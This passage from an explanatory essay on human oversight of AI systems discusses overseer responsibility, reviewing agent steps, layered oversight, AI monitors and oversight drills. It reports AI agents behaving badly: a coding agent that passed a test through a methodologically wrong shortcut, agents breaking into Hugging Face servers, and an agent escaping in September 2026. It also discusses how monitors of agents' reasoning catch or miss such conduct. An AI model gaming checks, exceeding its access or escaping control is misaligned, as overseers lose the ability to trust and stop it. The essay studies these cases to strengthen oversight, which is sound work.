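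The Tempe crash is harder to classify. The operator had the power to prevent the collision, since she had working brakes and a clear view of the road if she looked up. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. An Arizona prosecutor had found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable, but the NTSB had listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. The company is still at fault even though she is too, because several parties can be responsible for the same outcome.

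Overseers seem to notice when they lack real control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about how overseers feel, and a manager or a court may still blame them.

### Seeing how an AI agent reached its result

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies building AI agents give users plenty of ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, but too little help knowing when to use them. Their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

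In one task, an agent had to use video data to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then an average for the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the test marked it correct. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. On another set of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer.

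Reviewing every step can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which a person checking how they got the answer would need about half an hour to read.

The laboratory had a quicker check for another task, in which an agent worked out when a fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines showing their positions on a graph should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, a biologist can see at a glance that something is wrong with the data. But even a well-chosen display helps with only some errors. If the agent mixes up two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label moves by one frame and the graph still looks fine.

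These cases are good evidence that a correct-looking result can hide a bad method. They are weaker evidence about watching agents live, because the team examined the runs afterwards. They also come from a single laboratory. Passi and Singh's advice to builders, such as letting a user click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, is only a proposal.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied how oversight feels to the person doing it. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades, or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade too generously.

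Participants wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues combined these wishes with research on job design into twelve considerations for designers. The workshops are evidence of what overseers want, but a different study would have to test whether people catch more errors with the preferred interface. Still, bored and frustrated overseers are unlikely to keep their intentions "fitting" for long.

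### Dividing oversight among people and organizations

A single overseer rarely has all the power and information the job requires. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, a developer might look for declining quality across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might have the power to order retraining.

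The middle layer can be the important one. At Fort Totten, the control center could do almost nothing in the last minute, but the loss-of-shunt tool could have exposed the fault days earlier. Gaube and colleagues also define effective oversight as oversight that lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing an overseer is not enough. Their framework grew out of a research seminar and includes a template for describing oversight in different fields. They offer it as a way of organizing the work, not as proof that hospitals using it will have fewer accidents.

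The division becomes harder when a system crosses from one organization into another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive setting, any single organization can apply fewer of the controls.

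During the break-in at Hugging Face, of the two companies, only OpenAI could stop its agents and only Hugging Face could repair its servers. Each could have helped the other sooner if both had known what was happening, which is a practical reason to agree in advance on a contact who answers at any hour.

Inside OpenAI, the problem was getting information to someone who could act on it. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, proposes that a safety team assess findings from both research and security staff before risky work resumes, and that it have authority to refuse a restart. On July 7, such a team might have connected the message board with the compromised service. It would also have needed time to look and managers willing to accept a delay.

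Outside overseers also have conflicts of interest. Singh notes that the evaluation group METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced some of its judgments as it drafted and redacted its report on the incident. METR stands by its main conclusions. But an inspector who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften criticism. A right of access that the company cannot withdraw would make it easier for the inspector to criticize the company openly.

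### AI systems as monitors

Another AI model can check everything an agent writes, around the clock, but people still have to assess its alerts and act on them. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor flags one in a thousand. If a person needs ten minutes to assess each alert, the 1,000 alerts take 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. If the company employs only three reviewers, most of the alerts will go unread.

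Each alert therefore needs a named owner or an automatic response. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an automatic response in its auto-review mode, where a second model examines commands that require special permission before they run and either blocks a risky one or asks the user. The research tests in July did not use auto-review, but in preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested from the Hugging Face incident.

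No monitor was checking the agents' written reasoning either. OpenAI says the present form of this monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. Before the incident, the company had used it mainly to monitor its own staff's use of coding agents. It is quite plausible that a monitor would have caught something, especially as the agents were active for days.

OpenAI's claim involves hindsight, and a page would still have gone to staff, who had read a correct alert on June 27 and let the run continue. The extra day would have prevented the breach only if staff had used it to stop the agents, so the new duty to pause matters at least as much as the earlier warning.

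In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic discusses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs in production, but Lindsey's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside a model as it works, does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

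The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's is about written reasoning in one past case, while Lindsey's is about a different technique and future cases. A monitor could catch the July break-in and still miss too many others to serve as the main safeguard. Lindsey's statement is the better guide to how far a company should rely on such tools today, partly because Anthropic has little to gain from understating how well its own tools work. However, it does not show that monitors of written reasoning are equally unreliable. An outsider would need error rates for both kinds of monitor, measured on new runs, to compare them.

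Until someone publishes such figures, it makes sense to use AI monitors in addition to firm limits on what an agent can reach. A block on internet access, for example, doesn't depend on a monitor recognizing a problem. It also helps to give monitors different jobs, as Shin did in the radiology trial by adding a second model with a broader task.

### Testing whether oversight works

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or response time, so an organization that wants to know whether its overseers could prevent an accident has to test them. Each condition requires a somewhat different test.

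| Check | What to measure | Condition it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced test alarm at a random hour | Whether anyone answers and correctly identifies the fault | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Timed response | Minutes from the alarm to the corrective action, including the slowest responses | Causal power |
| Stop drill | Time from the decision to a safe state, and anything still running afterwards | Causal power |
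| Exercise in which stopping is expensive and the evidence is unclear | Whether staff stop, and how managers treat them afterwards | Fitting intentions |

A shutdown drill has to use the real control. At Buncefield, pressing the emergency stop once would have revealed that nobody had connected it. When an agent escaped in September 2026, OpenAI learned that its automatic shutdown could fail. A drill the week before might have revealed this without an escape.

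A few tests can reveal that oversight is broken, but showing that it is highly reliable takes many more. A team that handles 30 test alarms without a miss could still plausibly be missing as many as one in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, it would have to handle about 300 in a row, which would take almost six years at one test a week.

Test alarms may also improve performance, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people doing a task modeled on baggage screening missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent. Airports use a related idea when they insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In a control room where one alarm in a hundred is real,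 adding five realistic tests to every hundred alarms would raise the share that deserve a response from 1 percent to nearly 6. It is reasonable to guess that operators would then answer more of the real alarms, but each control room would have to check.

The evidence on training is mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had encountered an automated system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. They also report Green's finding that such measures have had inconsistent benefits. Skitka's flight simulator experiment likewise found only a partial benefit. OpenAI has announced automated probes that regularly test whether its controls are working, a sensible plan that has not yet been shown to work.

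None of this establishes that test alarms and stop drills reduce accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that decades of drills at a single plant could fail to show whether the drills work. Drills also interrupt production and add alarms for people who may already have too many. A badly run test can disable the safeguard being tested, as probably happened with the high-level switch at Buncefield.
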